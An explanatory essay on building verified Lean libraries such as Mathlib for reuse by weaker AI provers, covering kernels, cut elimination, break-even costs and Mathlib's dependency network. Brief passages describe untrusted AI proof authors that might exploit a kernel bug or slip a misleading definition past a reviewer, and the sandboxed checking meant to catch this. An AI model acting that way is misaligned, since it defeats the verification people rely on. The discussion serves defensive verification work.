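# Building Verified Libraries Once So That Weaker AI Provers Can Reuse Them

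## What the strategy is and what it needs

A formal library is a maintained collection of machine-checked definitions, theorems, proof-writing programs and software components that people and AI systems can reuse. Producing a machine-checked proof from scratch takes a lot of work. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri et al., 2026) cites seL4, an operating system core whose correctness proof took over 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines of formal specification and proof, an effort that most companies could hardly justify. Proving takes much less work when the parts already exist. The strategy is therefore for human experts or frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) to build a library once, so that weaker provers, meaning smaller, cheaper or less capable AI models, can do the routine proving and keep the proofs working afterwards.

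### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, using definitions, statements and proofs that people write in an exact language. Such programs have existed since the late 1960s (Kontorovich, 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come*). Isabelle and Rocq are both established, but Lean matters most for AI. Leonardo de Moura originally developed Lean at Microsoft Research to certify bug-free code. The user writes a line, and Lean accepts it or reports an error. When nothing remains to prove, Lean displays "No goals".

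Here is a complete Lean proof:

```lean
theorem not_a_fraction (q : ℚ) : (q : ℝ) ≠ Real.sqrt 2 := by
  intro h
  exact irrational_sqrt_two ⟨q, h⟩
```

The first line states a theorem named `not_a_fraction`, which says that any rational number q, regarded as a real number, does not equal the square root of 2. The word `by` opens the proof. In the second line, we assume that q does equal the square root of 2 and call that assumption `h`, which leaves a contradiction to find. The third line completes the proof using the fact that the square root of 2 is irrational, which contradicts `h` because q is a fraction.

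The proof above cites `irrational_sqrt_two`, a theorem in Lean's community-maintained mathematical library, Mathlib, and that theorem contains nearly all the mathematics. A lemma is a named, proved statement that later proofs can cite. Citing one can make a proof much shorter, even for a result this elementary. Kontorovich translated the textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational into Lean with the help of the AI model Claude, and the result was 140 lines long. Searching Mathlib would have reduced it to one citation.

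`intro` and `exact` are tactics, programs that build part of a proof when a user or an AI calls them by name. These two are among the simplest, while others search for long stretches of argument on their own. An AI model can guess which tactic to call next. Neither the tactics nor the model has to be reliable, because only the kernel determines what counts as proved.

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects finished proofs. Whatever produced a proof, the kernel receives a full record of it in its own minimal language and checks that record against a fixed set of rules. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that tactics therefore need no trust, however complicated they are. A university course text, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, summarizes this as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes." In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies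 It?* (2026), de Moura puts a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit in full.

So trust in a proof doesn't depend on its author's competence. A weak model can submit a thousand wrong proofs and lose only computing time, and if the next one passes, it establishes the statement as firmly as a Fields medallist's proof would.

Honesty is harder to ensure than competence. The kernel checks that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement its author meant. A definition that passes the checker but means something else (a misformalization) will support valid proofs of the wrong thing. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and sets out a procedure for checking them. Someone trustworthy writes a file containing only the statement, and the untrusted author submits the same statement with a proof. A tool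 called comparator then builds the submission in a sandbox, confirms that the two statements match down to the definitions they use, rejects unapproved axioms, and can run the proof through several independently written kernels. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one of these kernels, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can recheck all of Mathlib. Kernels have bugs too, and Lean's July 28, 2026 release fixed one that could let a false theorem through. A second kernel lowers that risk but doesn't remove it.

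Under this procedure, an AI-written library can include lemmas from an untrusted model with little risk, because the kernels check every lemma that a submitted proof cites. Untrusted definitions are still a risk, so people have to read the statement being proved and every definition it depends on.

### Lemmas, tactics and verified components

A lemma saves work only if its user can find it and it fits their problem. A tactic packages a method, so its user does not need to know which lemmas apply. For example, a tactic for linear arithmetic takes a linear arithmetic goal and builds the proof, which the kernel checks like any other. Lean tactics are Lean programs and, according to the Lean manual, are ready to use as soon as somebody defines them, so any project can add its own.

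It is not obvious in advance whether a weaker prover needs a library of lemmas or stronger automation. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes an AI agent that proved the correctness of programs for graphics chips, which are also called kernels. The experimenters emptied its lemma library before each problem, and the agent kept proving the same facts again. The main one was that if every cell written so far in the output array is right, every written cell is still right after one more correct write. The paper recommends stronger automation rather than a lemma library, and predicts that it would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker models. On some families of problems, the weaker model fell behind more because it couldn't re-prove standard facts within its budget than because of the programs it wrote. The prediction is untested, which is a reason to run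 the experiment with the automation in place.

A verified software component is working code with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, the formal statement of what it must or must not do. Its users call the code and rely on the specification without rechecking the proof. *VeriBase* (2026) surveys libraries that offer such components. The verification language Dafny comes with pre-verified standard libraries for common operations, and VSTlib specifies C components such as memory allocation and locks. VSTlib proves some of its implementations correct but takes the specifications of others as axioms. Users of a component have to trust the kernel that checks the proof, as a mathematician citing a lemma does, and also a compiler, because the code has to run.

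Know-how can be reused too. The workflow in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) keeps lesson files and records of failed approaches next to its verified lemmas, and a technique from a proof about graph algorithms later helped with proofs about transition systems, a quite different subject. Such notes are useful alongside a formal library, but a kernel can't check them, so they don't carry the library's guarantees.

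### The claim in four parts

The strategy comes down to a claim with four parts, each of which could fail while the others hold:

1. Experts or frontier models can do the hard work once.
2. Other people and other models can reuse the products.
3. Reuse brings routine proofs within reach of weaker provers.
4. Upkeep costs less than reuse saves.

There is little doubt that verified libraries can be reused. Mathlib runs to nearly two million lines, and Lean's website lists industrial users that include Amazon's SampCert, a library of verified algorithms for protecting individuals' data. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a 2025 workshop where 57 young researchers worked on the prime number theorem, among other things. The theorem was first proved more than a century ago, so the work was worthwhile because of the definitions and lemmas it left for later users. It is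 less certain whether existing libraries cover the particular task a user has.

Proving a lemma once does not make it ready for a library. Kontorovich tells of an awkward step about the Riemann zeta function that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved for him. Lean accepted the proof, but even an expert could barely follow it. He did not mind, because he needed the result and had no plans to put the proof into Mathlib, which would have taken more work. AI has since made writing formal proofs much faster. By de Moura's account, one mathematician with an AI agent formalized the prime number theorem in three weeks, in 25,000 lines, where an earlier effort had needed over a year and dozens of contributors. The raw material for a library can now be produced quickly, but whether others can build on it has to be tested separately.

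The gain to weaker provers needs the most direct evidence, which is a comparison of the same weak model on the same problems with and without the library. This gain cannot be inferred from the library's quality. Mathlib holds over 200,000 theorems, and a model that cannot pick out the few it needs is not much better off than a model without the library.

Verified libraries also need upkeep. De Moura calls each verified component a permanent public good, whose users inherit its proofs. In the same essay, he warns that proofs which rely on heuristic solvers often break when the solver changes, or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. He offers this as an argument for Lean's more transparent style of proof, and it may well be a good one. But a component lasts only as long as somebody repairs it, and how much work that takes is an empirical question. The strategy's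 success probably depends most on the amount of repair work and on how much the libraries help weaker provers.

### Why it matters for AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone cannot make a safety-critical AI system trustworthy, because testers can always miss a failure. It proposes that such a system carry a quantitative guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear plants do. The guarantee needs three things: a specification of which effects are acceptable; a world model, which formally describes the environment in which the system acts; and a verifier, which produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world as the model describes it.

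One of their examples is synthesizing DNA and similar molecules to order. The specification is to refuse sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and to accept beneficial ones. The world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier must establish for each sequence that the risk stays below a conservative bound. Their example of translating a program from C to Rust is far more tractable, because the specification is that the two programs behave alike, and the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and things an attacker can do.

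Critics of the proposal doubt that anybody can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model those assumptions are at least written down and the model can include its own uncertainty. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, the guarantee falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps, and adding lemmas to the library cannot make up for that loss.

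Libraries can reduce the work of verification. Verifying even simple properties of software takes highly specialised labour, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI systems below the threshold of serious danger could supply it. They pictured an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and is allowed only to "grow a library of formal facts". It would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, so it would have little information about the rest of the world and little scope for seeking power. They also expected that once good specifications and verification methods exist, checking the next AI system would take much less work than checking the first.

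In early 2026 an AI agent, Claude, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, for inputs under a gigabyte. Claude is a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving. Capable provers like it have the broad knowledge of the world that the restricted agent would have lacked.

Reusable modules could help return to the original idea. If experts and strong models supply the definitions, tactics and difficult lemmas, and people review the definitions once, a smaller model can write the everyday proofs, so the most capable and least trusted systems need not write them all. The kernel checks each proof, so the author's trustworthiness hardly matters for the proof itself. It still matters for other reasons. Lean tactics are programs that can do anything on the machine that runs them, according to its manual,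 and a stronger model is presumably more likely to find a hole in a kernel or get a misleading definition past a tired reviewer. Smaller models also cost less to use.

### Who has proposed shared libraries

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can demand safety proofs even from AI systems whose workings nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues summarize the plan as starting with fairly simple hardware (sensors, memory, processors) that comes with proofs of compliance, then combining these modules into larger systems whose verification builds on that of the parts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* also includes building systems from smaller verified components among its research directions.

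Computer scientists have proposed something similar for ordinary software. CSLib is meant to be for computer science what Mathlib is for mathematics. It would contain verified algorithms and data structures, as well as an intermediate language, Boole, into which tools would translate code from languages such as Rust and C++. Developers could then build secure systems from parts that already have proofs. De Moura wants to go further and rebuild the foundations of the software stack this way, from cryptography and file parsers to databases and compilers. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) proposes SpecLib, a library of specifications alone. It would hold agreed formal definitions of what a database read or write does and which outcomes are acceptable when many happen at once, so that AI agents and human designers need not write each specification from scratch. These are mostly plans.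 Barrett and colleagues themselves describe the amount of computer science formalized in Lean as quite limited, and experts built most existing verification libraries by hand.

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work on world models through its Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to build a common platform for maintaining formal world models and specifications and for checking proofs against them. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the agency has since moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own models into open-source tools for fleets of AI agents that produce verified work, because frontier models improved faster than expected. The agency also now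 considers timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely. The programme is due to conclude at the end of 2027, and Ammann lists who will maintain, document and govern the tools after that as an open question.

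## Deciding whether a library will pay for itself

A library is worth building when it saves more work in later proofs than people put into building and maintaining it. Logicians have known since the 1930s that proofs can in principle do without lemmas, and since the late 1970s that some proofs become impossibly long without them. Those results are about the length of proofs, but a weaker prover's problem is finding them, and a large library can make a proof harder to find even while making it shorter.

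### How much lemmas shorten a proof

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. One proof establishes a statement A, a second derives a conclusion C from A, and the two together prove C. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved the cut elimination theorem, which shows how to turn any proof in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") into one without cuts.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a small example in Lean, where the goal is to prove a ≤ c + 1 given a ≤ b and b ≤ c. The proof first establishes a ≤ c, names that fact, and then cites it to get the result. To eliminate the cut, we replace the name with the proof of a ≤ c. This duplicates nothing, because the proof cites the fact only once. If it cited the fact five times, we would need five copies, and if each copy cited another lemma five times, we would need 25 copies of that lemma's proof.

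*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) gives an example, restated here with whole numbers, that shows how fast the copies add up. Suppose 0 has some property, and whenever a number has it, so does the next one. We want to prove that 1,024 has it, without using mathematical induction. With no lemmas, we have to apply the rule 1,024 times. With lemmas, we apply the rule twice to show that the property carries over from any x to x + 2, apply that lemma twice to get from x to x + 4, and so on. Ten such lemmas, at two steps each, get us to 1,024. To reach 2¹⁰⁰, we would need about 200 steps with lemmas and more than 10³⁰ without. Hetzl and colleagues compare the proof with lemmas to binary notation and the one without to tally marks.

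Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that the gap can be far wider than this. Buss (2012) explains the construction, which also involves reaching a huge number from 0, in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*. It uses a series of properties, each more complicated than the last, such that if x has one, then 2ˣ has the one before it. Starting at 0 and working down the series, we get 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with almost 20,000 digits. Each extra level adds only a little to the proof with lemmas, but a proof without them has to apply the add-one rule at least as many times as the number it reaches. Pudlak (1998) notes in *The Lengths of Proofs* that no fixed number of repeated exponentials can bound this growth. Buss found that the height of the tower of exponentials almost matches how deeply the lemmas' statements are nested, so the most extreme savings come from complicated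 lemmas rather than from many simple ones.

*Don't eliminate cut* (Boolos, 1984) gives an inference that can be proved in a few pages with lemmas, but any proof of it in a standard cut-free system would be too long to write down in the physical universe. The lemmas are therefore necessary in practice, even though the longer proof exists as a mathematical object.

Ordinary proofs are nowhere near this extreme. Aryal measured the intermediate claims inside about 143,000 Mathlib proofs and found that 74 percent of those claims are used exactly once, which organizes a proof but doesn't shorten it. A claim whose proof has size p, and which the main proof uses u times, saves space only if

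(u − 1) × p > u + 1

Sharing a claim reduces total size when the copies it avoids are larger than the text needed to name and cite it. A ten-step proof used twice passes this test easily (10 > 3), and a claim used once never passes. Aryal found that sharing could halve at most 2.3 percent of the proofs in any of the collections compared, although AI-written proofs achieve less of the available saving than Mathlib's do. Sharing saves more when several proofs use the same named lemma. Replacing every citation of a project's own lemmas with the full proof would slightly more than double the size of the median Mathlib project.

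### How much lemmas help the search

Suppose a prover has 10 choices at each step and no way to tell which is right. A 12-step proof is then one of 10¹² possible paths. If someone supplies two intermediate statements that divide the proof into three pieces of four steps each, the prover can search for each piece separately, because the kernel confirms a piece as soon as it is complete. The three searches cover 3 × 10⁴ paths in total, about 33 million times fewer. This saving doesn't depend on reuse, so a lemma that is used only once can make a proof much easier to find, even though it can't make the proof shorter.

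A stronger prover gains less. If it can narrow each step down to two choices, the whole proof has 4,096 paths and the three pieces have 48 in total, so the intermediate statements make the search only about 85 times smaller. This is a reason to expect weaker provers to benefit most from a library, if they can tell which lemmas to use.

Finding the right lemmas may be hard, because every lemma in a library adds a choice at every step. Suppose the library already contains the three lemmas a proof needs, so the prover only has to cite them in the right order. If the library holds L lemmas in all and the prover has 10 other choices at each step, a blind search covers (10 + L)³ paths. With just the three lemmas, that is 2,197 paths. With about 10,000 lemmas it is 10¹², which is no better than having no library. With 200,000, roughly the number of theorems in Mathlib, it is 8 × 10¹⁵, or 8,000 times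 as many.

Premise selection, choosing the few lemmas a proof needs from a large library, can recover most of the saving. With a shortlist of 100 lemmas at each step, the search falls to about 1.3 million paths. But each shortlist has to contain the right lemma. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, the shortlists include all three needed lemmas only 73 percent of the time.

The shortlist can be longer when each lemma replaces more steps. If lemmas cut the 12 steps to three, the prover can consider almost 10,000 of them at each step before the search becomes longer than it was without a library. The limit falls to 90 if they cut the proof to six steps, and to 11 if they cut it to nine. A library whose lemmas each save only a little work therefore needs much more accurate selection than one whose lemmas save a lot. Trained provers don't choose blindly, so the actual numbers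 will differ, but they face the same trade-off.

Designers of automated theorem provers have usually avoided lemmas for a related reason. As Hetzl and colleagues explain, every formula in a cut-free proof (one without lemmas) comes from the theorem itself, which leaves a prover far fewer formulas to consider. A prover that may use lemmas also has to invent them, and it could try infinitely many. A library helps by giving the prover a finite list of lemmas to choose from.

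Somebody still has to decide what goes on the list. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) show in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that collecting true statements indiscriminately gains little. Joining ten true statements in pairs with "and", then repeatedly pairing the results, produces roughly 10³² statements after five rounds, practically all worthless. They suggest rating a theorem by dividing the total length of the statements in its simplest proof by the length of its own statement. A high score means that the theorem is quick to cite but laborious to prove again. They also point out that remembering a result may use more resources than it saves if the result is easy to re-prove.

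### How far Mathlib compresses its proofs

Mathlib's own structure gives some idea of how much a large library can save. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, argue that the mathematics people value differs from the mass of valid deductions because nested definitions and lemmas can compress it. They took three measurements of Mathlib's definitions, lemmas and theorems:

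- The wrapped length is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in an element's Lean source.
- The unwrapped length is the number of primitive terms left after we replace every reference with its contents, over and over, until only Lean's core terms remain. If a lemma cites an element of unwrapped length 100 twice and one of length 30 once, its own unwrapped length is 230.
- The depth is the length of the longest chain of references from an element down to the primitives.

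A simple algebraic model helps interpret these numbers. In this model, a monoid is a collection of strings that we can join together, and a macro is a single symbol that stands for a longer string, much as a lemma's name stands for its proof. The goal is to find the largest r such that s symbols, including macros, are enough to write every string of up to r basic symbols.

In a free abelian monoid the order of the symbols makes no difference, so we only need to count them. If there is just one basic symbol, the strings are tallies, or in other words whole numbers. Let us add macros for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Then 27 symbols are enough for any number up to 999 (at most nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones), and 36 are enough for any number up to 9,999. The paper's place-notation theorem generalizes this. With n basic symbols, and macros for the powers of a base b, the reach of s symbols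 grows in proportion to

b^(s / (n(b − 1)))

The reach grows exponentially, even though the number of macros grows only with the logarithm of the reach.

In a free monoid, order matters, and macros help much less. There are nʳ strings of length r, far too many for a modest set of macros to abbreviate. Even if the number of macros of each length grows polynomially with that length, the reach of s symbols stays below a fixed multiple of s. The paper's construction for exceeding this linear bound needs exponentially many macros.

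Aksenov and colleagues found that Mathlib looks more like place notation than the free monoid, even though formal proofs are strings in which order matters. They analysed a version from October 2025 with about 464,000 elements. The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, while the median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens down to a depth of about 300. The longest element, a result in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. Mathlib's contributors have evidently built on earlier work hundreds of levels deep without writing longer and longer entries.

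However, the figure of 10¹⁰⁴ exaggerates the work saved. It counts a repeated part every time it occurs, and Pudlak notes that a ban on reusing earlier lines can by itself make a proof exponentially longer. The figure is also the length of one particular expansion, and the same theorem may have a much shorter proof from the primitives.

A monoid model also cannot show whether an actual prover would benefit. It counts the symbols in a finished expression and ignores the search for them, so it treats choosing the right macro out of 200,000 as no harder than choosing it out of three. The Mathlib data record how often one element cites another but not in what order, and a prover has to get the order right. Finally, many Mathlib elements are abbreviations or trivial special cases. Aksenov and colleagues could not identify which elements do the compressing, and they call finding the important ones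 a deep open problem. Anyone planning a new library has the same problem when deciding what to put in it.

### A break-even calculation

For a particular project, we can measure the costs and savings in dollars. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's cost per attempt by its success rate to get the expected cost of one correct answer. If a prover costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 2 percent of the time, it needs an average of 50 attempts, or $25, to prove a statement.

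Let C₀ be the cost per proved statement without the library and C₁ the cost with it. If the library costs B to build and U a year to maintain, and people use it for N proofs a year over T years, it pays for itself when

N × T × (C₀ − C₁) > B + U × T

The figures in this example are invented. A library costs $200,000 to build and $40,000 a year to maintain, and a team uses it for 5,000 proofs a year over five years. Without the library, each proved statement costs $25, as above. With it, each attempt costs $0.60, because the prover also has to search the library and read what it finds, but the success rate rises to 20 percent, so each proved statement costs $3. The library saves $22 per proof, or $550,000 over 25,000 proofs. Building and maintaining it costs $400,000 over the same period, so the gain is $150,000. The library would break even at about 18,200 proofs.

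The table shows what happens when we halve or double one input at a time, always in the unfavourable direction.

| Change | Gain or loss over five years |
|---|---|
| None | +$150,000 |
| Success rate with the library falls from 20% to 10% | +$75,000 |
| Building cost doubles | −$50,000 |
| Yearly upkeep doubles | −$50,000 |
| Number of proofs halves | −$125,000 |
| Success rate without the library rises from 2% to 4% | −$162,500 |

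Whether a library pays for itself depends most on how well the prover does without it. If that success rate were a little over 2.6 percent instead of 2 percent, the gain would disappear, but the success rate with the library could fall from 20 percent to below 7 percent before the library made a loss. These figures are invented, but the same is true of any library that pays for itself. The cost of doing all the proofs without the library is then the largest amount in the formula, so a small percentage change in that cost affects the result more than the same change in anything else.

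This baseline is easy to get wrong because the formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a prover that fails on a statement may succeed on a later attempt. But a 2 percent success rate could also mean that the prover always proves two statements in a hundred and never proves the other 98. The first two would then cost $0.50 each, the others could not be proved at any price, and the $25 average would not be correct for any of them. Erol and colleagues define the cost separately for each problem and estimate success rates from repeated attempts, which would distinguish the two cases.

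The sensible comparison is with the cheapest alternative to the library, which for Erol and colleagues may be another model or a human expert. Comparing only with the same prover working without the library can make any library that helps seem worth building, because the cost of a statement that the prover never proves on its own is infinite. Suppose that in our example a frontier model can do the same proofs without the library at $5 per attempt, with a success rate of 50 percent. Each proof then costs $10 on average, compared with $25 for the weaker prover without the library. Measured against the frontier model, the library saves $7 per proof instead of $22, and the gain of $150,000 becomes a loss of $225,000.

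The alternatives also get cheaper while the library is in use. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months in the year to February 2025. If the price of an attempt in our original example halved every year, both with and without the library, the savings over five years would fall from $550,000 to about $213,000. Cheaper AI would also reduce the cost of upkeep, and people might want more proofs once each one cost less, but falling prices still favour libraries that recover their cost quickly.

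A team can break even sooner by reusing an existing library instead of building one. If the team in our example could take its lemmas from an existing library and pay only for upkeep, it would break even at about 9,100 proofs, half as many as before.

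## How Mathlib grew and how its parts depend on each other

Mathlib is usually the existing library to reuse for mathematics in Lean. Records of what later projects took from it, and of how its own parts use each other, are better evidence than its size of how much work it saves later authors, since even a large library is little help if it lacks something their proofs need.

### Growth since 2017

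Mathlib began in 2017. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022) reports around a million lines of code, and *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.9 million. The table combines Brasca's other counts with counts from *Formalising the Bruhat-Tits Tree* (2025) and *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026). The 2022 figures predate the library's move to Lean 4.

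| Date | Theorems | Definitions | Contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 99,058 | 41,257 | 275 | Brasca |
| May 2025 | about 200,000 | about 100,000 | not given | *Formalising the Bruhat-Tits Tree* |
| August 2026 | 285,000 | 135,000 | 770 | Rothgang |

Counts of the same version of Mathlib can differ by a factor of two. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the version of February 2, 2026, for which Lean lists 499,732 named objects. The paper's dependency graph contains 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and other named items), including 243,725 theorems. A tool that read the source files found 235,586 declarations, including 170,985 theorems.

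Part of the difference comes from theorems that no person wrote. When an author proves a·b = b·a for multiplication, a marker in the source can make Lean generate the matching theorem a + b = b + a, so one piece of human work counts as two theorems. The graph also includes about 90,000 declarations that the researchers could not match to a Mathlib file, mostly parts of Lean itself. In October 2025, Aksenov and colleagues counted about 464,000 elements. The count four months later was lower, at 308,129, because it covered a different set of elements, not because the library had shrunk. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* once showed 220,675 theorems, a figure that is now far too low.

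### One library instead of many

Two older collections have more lines of code than Mathlib. Baanen and colleagues put the Mizar Mathematical Library at 3.7 million lines and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs at 4.8 million. About half of the Archive's articles analyse or verify particular algorithms, so the Mizar library is arguably the larger library of mathematics.

Line counts are a poor way to compare libraries across proof assistants, though. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (Carneiro, 2016) proves the first of these theorems in 5,100 lines of Metamath. An earlier Isabelle proof had 19,713 lines, but after compression Carneiro's file was 60 percent larger. Size is also a poor guide to what people can do with a library. Rocq's Mathematical Components library has only 150,000 lines, yet people have used Rocq to prove the four colour theorem and the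 Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result about finite groups. For complex analysis, Baanen and colleagues still consider the Archive the strongest.

The Archive consists of separate articles, which can build on each other. Rothgang compares it to LeanPool, a collection of Lean projects outside Mathlib whose definitions may duplicate or conflict. Any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other, so Mathlib's contributors want all its parts to be compatible and keep them in a single library.

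Keeping Mathlib's parts compatible takes work. Brasca gives the example of multiplying the polynomial 1 + X by 3. Mathlib could do this by adding the polynomial to itself repeatedly or by multiplying each coefficient by 3. The results are equal, but Lean did not treat them as equal by definition, so an author could face the goal 3·(1 + X) = 3·(1 + X) and find that the usual one-word proof failed. Sébastien Gouëzel solved the problem by changing a basic definition, which meant editing 117 files. If the two kinds of multiplication had been in separate libraries, everyone who combined them would have had to deal with the conflict.

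Mathlib's contributors combine its parts a great deal. The library has 32 top-level directories, such as algebra and topology. Li and colleagues found that 51 percent of the dependencies they could trace to a file at both ends run from one directory to another. Category theory is the most self-contained subject. When an algorithm grouped declarations by their dependencies alone, it put 97 percent of category theory in a single group, a much higher share than for any other major subject.

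### What research projects took from it

People have used Mathlib to formalize recent research, including a new upper bound on diagonal Ramsey numbers, a method for turning a sphere inside out, and a proof of Marton's polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Terence Tao and collaborators formalized that proof in three weeks, before the paper was submitted to a journal.

The best figures on how much a formal proof reuses from existing libraries come from the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had small doubts about the argument. A team of around 15 people finished it in July 2022. By Brasca's count, the result depends on 24,780 declarations, of which 18,173 (73 percent) came from Mathlib, 1,082 from Lean's core and 5,525 from the project itself.

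Mathlib then averaged about seven lines per theorem or definition, so the declarations the team borrowed come to roughly 130,000 lines, compared with about 77,000 that the team wrote. Borrowing them probably saved less work than that, because Lean generated some of the declarations automatically and a team starting from nothing could have used less general versions. More than 32,000 of the team's own lines were background material that belonged in Mathlib but wasn't there yet.

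Carleson's theorem, which concerns the convergence of Fourier series, also needed a lot of groundwork, because little harmonic analysis existed in any proof assistant. In *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026) report that the project produced about 35,600 lines between June 2024 and July 2025. They intend to move 9,600 of those lines into Mathlib. By September 2026, Mathlib had accepted 111 contributions from the project, and these should make the next project in harmonic analysis easier to start.

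Mathlib's coverage varies a lot by subject. *Formalising the Bruhat-Tits Tree* reports that Mathlib had almost all the graph theory the project needed, but lacked suitable lemmas about matrices, which made that part of the work tedious. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that the project had to develop much of its geometric analysis itself. Mathlib was well over a million lines long by then, so its growth doesn't guarantee that it will help with a particular theorem.

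### What the dependency network shows about reuse

Li and colleagues recorded a dependency whenever the compiled statement or proof of one declaration mentions another. They found 8.4 million dependencies, or about 27 per declaration.

Lean's compiler inserted 74.2 percent of the dependencies. When an author writes a + 0 = a, Lean has to work out which addition and which zero the author means, and the compiled theorem then depends on the declarations that supply them. This is real reuse, and it takes almost no effort because neither a person nor an AI model has to look anything up. But it doesn't show that anyone searched the library and found a useful lemma. The remaining 2.2 million dependencies are better evidence of that, although tactics probably chose some of them.

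Of the dependencies between declarations, 43.9 percent appear only in the proof, 8.1 percent only in the statement, and 48 percent in both. A theorem's statement therefore already contains more than half of the finished theorem's dependencies, mostly the vocabulary used to state it. The prover or Lean's automation has to find the rest. Premise selection matters for these proof-only dependencies, which a library that supplied only definitions would leave out.

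When one Mathlib file imports another, it directly uses a median of 1.6 percent of what it imports. This figure describes one import at a time, so it doesn't mean that 98 percent of Mathlib goes to waste. If a file imports another that contains 50 declarations and directly uses two of them, the figure for that import is 4 percent. In 37 percent of imports, the file uses nothing directly, and the import only gives access to files further back in the chain of imports. Low use of each import is a reason to worry about compilation time, but the declarations that one file doesn't use may still be useful to others.

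A better sign of limited reuse is that 44.8 percent of the theorems in the graph are not cited by any other declaration. The median theorem has one citation, and by the formula given earlier for shared claims, a claim used once saves no space. Some of the uncited theorems are automatically generated twins of theorems that authors needed, and others are end results that only outside projects would cite. In the parts of the library that consist mainly of generated twins, 80 to 92 percent of theorems have no citations. In a group of lemmas about analytic functions, which people wrote as tools for later proofs, 15 percent have no citations.

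The most cited declaration, with 89,936 citations, lets Lean interpret a numeral such as 2 in whatever number system the author is using. The rule that everything equals itself is second, with 69,580. Some mathematical concepts also rank high, including categories (44,487), the real numbers (26,637) and topological spaces (25,310), while the Chinese remainder theorem is not in the top 100. A high count means that many declarations rely on the cited one, so changing it could break many proofs, but the count does not measure how much work the declaration saved.

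By the same formula, citing a fact that has a one-step proof never makes anything shorter, even if 69,580 proofs cite it. Counting direct citations also misses indirect use. If a hundred proofs cite a corollary of a deep theorem, the theorem itself may get only one citation. Li and colleagues also tried PageRank, which accounts for indirect use, but basic definitions and Lean's internal machinery still filled the top ten.

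Authors' judgments of importance match citation counts only loosely. Results they labelled "theorem" average 5.2 citations and those labelled "lemma" average 3.5, but 37 percent of the theorems have none. Neither citations nor labels are a good guide to what a new library should contain.

### Whether growth has made proofs cheaper

Between September 2022 and August 2026, the numbers of theorems and contributors in Mathlib both nearly tripled, so the number of theorems per contributor hardly changed, from about 360 to 370. More people working at the same rate could therefore explain the growth. If a larger library made new proofs much easier, each contributor should have been able to add theorems faster, so the steady ratio is evidence against a large reduction in effort. The evidence is weak because newer contributors have had less time to add theorems, later theorems may be harder to prove,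 and only 28 maintainers can accept new material.

Half of the Mathlib proofs written with tactics have at most two steps. We would expect such short proofs if authors rely on existing lemmas, but authors also shorten proofs by splitting long arguments into small lemmas. Even a two-step proof may have taken hours to find.

The de Bruijn factor, a common measure of the effort of formalization, is the size of the formal proof divided by the size of the text it formalizes. In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) achieved a factor below 1, where 4 is more typical, even though they used no language models and proved some steps that the original paper had left out. They attribute this to having already formalized the necessary theory of sums of sets, and to Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool, which calls on automatic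 provers and did much of the routine work. Their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Other Isabelle projects had far higher factors. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives estimates of 13 to 25 and attributes them to steps the original papers left implicit. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) reports a factor of at least 20 for one proof and calls the measure "highly inexact". The amount of detail in the original text can evidently change the factor so much that a low factor does not prove that a library is good.

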